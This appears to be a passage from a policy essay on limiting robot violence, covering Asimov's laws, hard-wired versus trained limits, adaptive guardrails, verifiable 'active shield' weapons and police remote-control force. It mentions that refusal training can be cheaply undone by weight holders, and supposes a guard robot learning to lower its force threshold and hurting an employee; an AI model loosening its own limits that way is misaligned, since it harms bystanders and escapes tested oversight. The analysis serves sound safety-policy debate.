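In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective points out that a robot can avoid harming people only if it knows its actions would harm them. One robot could be given an innocent-sounding reason to pour poison into a jug, and another could serve the drink. Neither would knowingly have broken the First Law. A household robot that follows instructions one at a time could be tricked the same way.

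These stories are better evidence against rules that a robot has to interpret than against hard limits. Asimov's robots have to work out what counts as harm, predict the consequences and decide which law comes first. A launcher whose firing circuit has no power does none of this. The First Law also includes a duty to rescue people, which is why the robots in "Little Lost Robot" interfered. Because a ban on firing weapons includes no such duty, it can leave a robot unable to help, but it can't drive the robot to do something drastic in the name of safety.

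Nobody has built the Three Laws into real robots. Froomkin and Colangelo start from this fact in *Self-Defense Against Robots*, their study of when Americans may legally use force against a machine. They note that without such laws, a robot can threaten a person's life, property or privacy, or appear to.

### Tools, tampering and enemies without limits

A simple ban works for a built-in launcher, but not for a household robot that needs a kitchen knife. For such a robot, a "ban on violence" is really a strict policy that fallible software has to carry out. That limitation is no reason to fit a launcher as well, because a robot that might misuse a knife once in a million meals is already dangerous, and a launcher would give it a second way to hurt people.

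Owners may also remove a limit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that anyone with access to an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo the usual training that makes it refuse requests. A trained refusal therefore offers little protection against an owner who runs the model on his own computer and wants to hurt somebody, though hardware limits are harder to remove.

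A built-in limit is worth having even if an owner can remove it. It still protects people from software errors, from hackers without physical access and from owners who act on impulse. It also makes responsibility clearer, because an owner who has cut through a seal and rewired a firing circuit can hardly claim that any resulting harm was an accident.

A more serious objection is that opponents will adopt no limits. Joh expects American police to resist any ban on lethally armed robots once criminals begin to use them, and thinks the US military could quickly drop its insistence on human control if an enemy used autonomous weapons against American soldiers. Skydio's chief executive made a related argument that soldiers, not Silicon Valley, should decide what soldiers need.

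A ban on violence against people would still allow a robot to attack other robots. Police could ram, net or jam a criminal's armed drone without hurting anyone. That would be enough against a machine acting alone, but not against the person who sent it. An army that used its robots only against enemy machines would give up a real advantage, as the fighting in Ukraine suggests. But what foreign armies do has no bearing on whether a warehouse owner's robot should be able to spray his employees.

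### Guardrails that adapt

Some designers want limits that change with experience. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) set out principles for humanoids that live and work among people. They call for "non-negotiable boundaries", including no physical harm, no coercion and no deception. Low-level controllers would enforce physical safety by limiting force and collision energy. Software above them would apply social and ethical rules, and the planner would reason about risk. As the risk rises, the robot should slow down, relax its joints and act less independently. It must never resist a human who pauses it or shuts it down.

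But they also want the AI system to "organically learn and adapt its guardrails" to new people and places. This makes sense for manners, since a robot should learn that one patient likes help standing up and another hates to be touched. A robot that treated every visit by the grandchildren as an emergency would also frustrate its owner.

Letting a robot adjust its limits through experience makes much less sense when those limits govern violence. After a month of break-ins, a guard robot might learn that people in the yard at night are usually burglars and lower its threshold for using force. It might then hurt a deaf employee who is working late and can't hear its warning. A malicious owner could also deliberately train the robot to lower its threshold little by little. And each change would leave the robot operating under limits that engineers hadn't tested.

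Liu and colleagues don't explain how a boundary can be both non-negotiable and adaptable. One possible answer, based on their layers, is to fix the limits on force in the low-level controllers and let the robot learn only within those limits. It could then learn to keep a greater distance from nervous people, but never to push harder than the controllers allow. The designers would still have to set those limits before the robot meets anybody.

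### Limits that a rival can check

*Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about war between states, instead calls for limits so stable that an enemy could rely on them. Patell and Guest worry that a rival might attack first if the United States seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They look for ways the United States could prove that it would not use that power to threaten another country's survival.

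One of their more speculative ideas is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested it in 1987. If a country's weapons physically could not strike first, its rivals would have less to fear. Patell and Guest list several conditions:

- Rivals would have to be able to check that the weapon really has the limit.
- The owner must not be able to remove the limit later, or secretly build replacement weapons without it.
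- Active shields would have to make up a large enough part of the arsenal, because otherwise the owner could attack with everything else.
- Neither side must be able to deceive the weapon. The owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked.

The last condition raises the same perception problem as the ethical governor, but with two governments actively trying to cause mistakes. Patell and Guest therefore see more promise in simpler limits such as geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area. The weapon then only has to detect its own location, not decide who started a war. For example, a missile could switch itself off when it enters a rival's airspace. They point out that nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised firing, although these restrain individual officers and not the country that owns the weapons.

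They don't expect governments to adopt active shields soon, and say it is far from obvious that the United States should. The idea is still useful for smaller robots. The warehouse owner could have a launcher that works only inside the fence, and an inspector could test that limit by carrying the launcher out to the street.

A guardrail that learns is harder to verify than a fixed limit, because it is meant to change and may no longer behave as it did when it was inspected.

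### Should a ban cover remote control?

Several arguments for a ban are much weaker when a person makes every decision. A legal commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, argued after the Dallas killing that the operator was as clearly accountable as if he had walked over and placed the bomb himself. The ACLU wrote that the choice of weapon does not necessarily change the constitutional test for police force, and that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations.

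Remote control might even reduce violence. Isaacs and colleagues report the argument that officers out of danger have more time and less fear, so they can hold their fire in ambiguous situations. They could also use a Taser, which works only at fairly close range, without risking their lives. For the same reason, a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, called it troubling that police would use a robot to kill. It argued that in most normal situations, a robot that can deliver a lethal attack can deliver tear gas or a stun grenade instead.

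Critics worry that operators will be less careful with a figure on a screen. They also worry that if several people watch the same video and share the decision, each may feel less responsible, though Isaacs and colleagues note that a group might also include calmer people. In its commentary, the Future of Life Institute shared EFF's concern that force could become routine. A 2020 opinion piece in the American magazine Reason called for a ban on machine force against people for a similar reason.

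Joh pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Use of police robot to kill Dallas shooting suspect* that courts usually ask whether a suspect was an immediate threat to officers or others. It is unclear how they should apply this test if the suspect threatens only a robot and the police are far away.

The case for banning autonomous force is stronger than the case for banning remote-controlled force, because the false-alarm calculation, Sparrow's argument and the dignity argument all apply mainly to machines that decide for themselves. Whether police should have remote-controlled weapons depends more on how trustworthy a particular police force is, and engineers can't build that trustworthiness into the robot.

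A ban limited to lethal force would be hard to maintain. Joh notes that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers, so a robot with a Taser can kill. A clearer rule would cover any weapon designed for use on people, as the Massachusetts bill does.

### Should it cover threats?

The Policing Project includes physical threats in its proposed moratorium, which makes sense because frightened people may panic or fight back. Even careful behaviour can look threatening. When the guard robot rolls closer to check what the man at the fence is holding, he sees a heavy machine coming towards him in the dark. If it also aims a launcher at him, he can't know that the launcher is locked.

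A threat does less harm than a shot, so by the false-alarm calculation it might be easier to justify. Scaring off one real attacker could outweigh frightening many employees by mistake. But if the robot can't fire, its threats are bluffs, and burglars would soon find that out. Arming it to make the threats credible brings back the risk of a wrongful shot.

A ban on threats would need to allow ordinary security work. The guard robot should be able to switch on its lights, film the man and announce that a human guard is coming. It might also be allowed to place itself between him and the watchman, as long as it moves slowly, keeps its distance and leaves both of them a way out.
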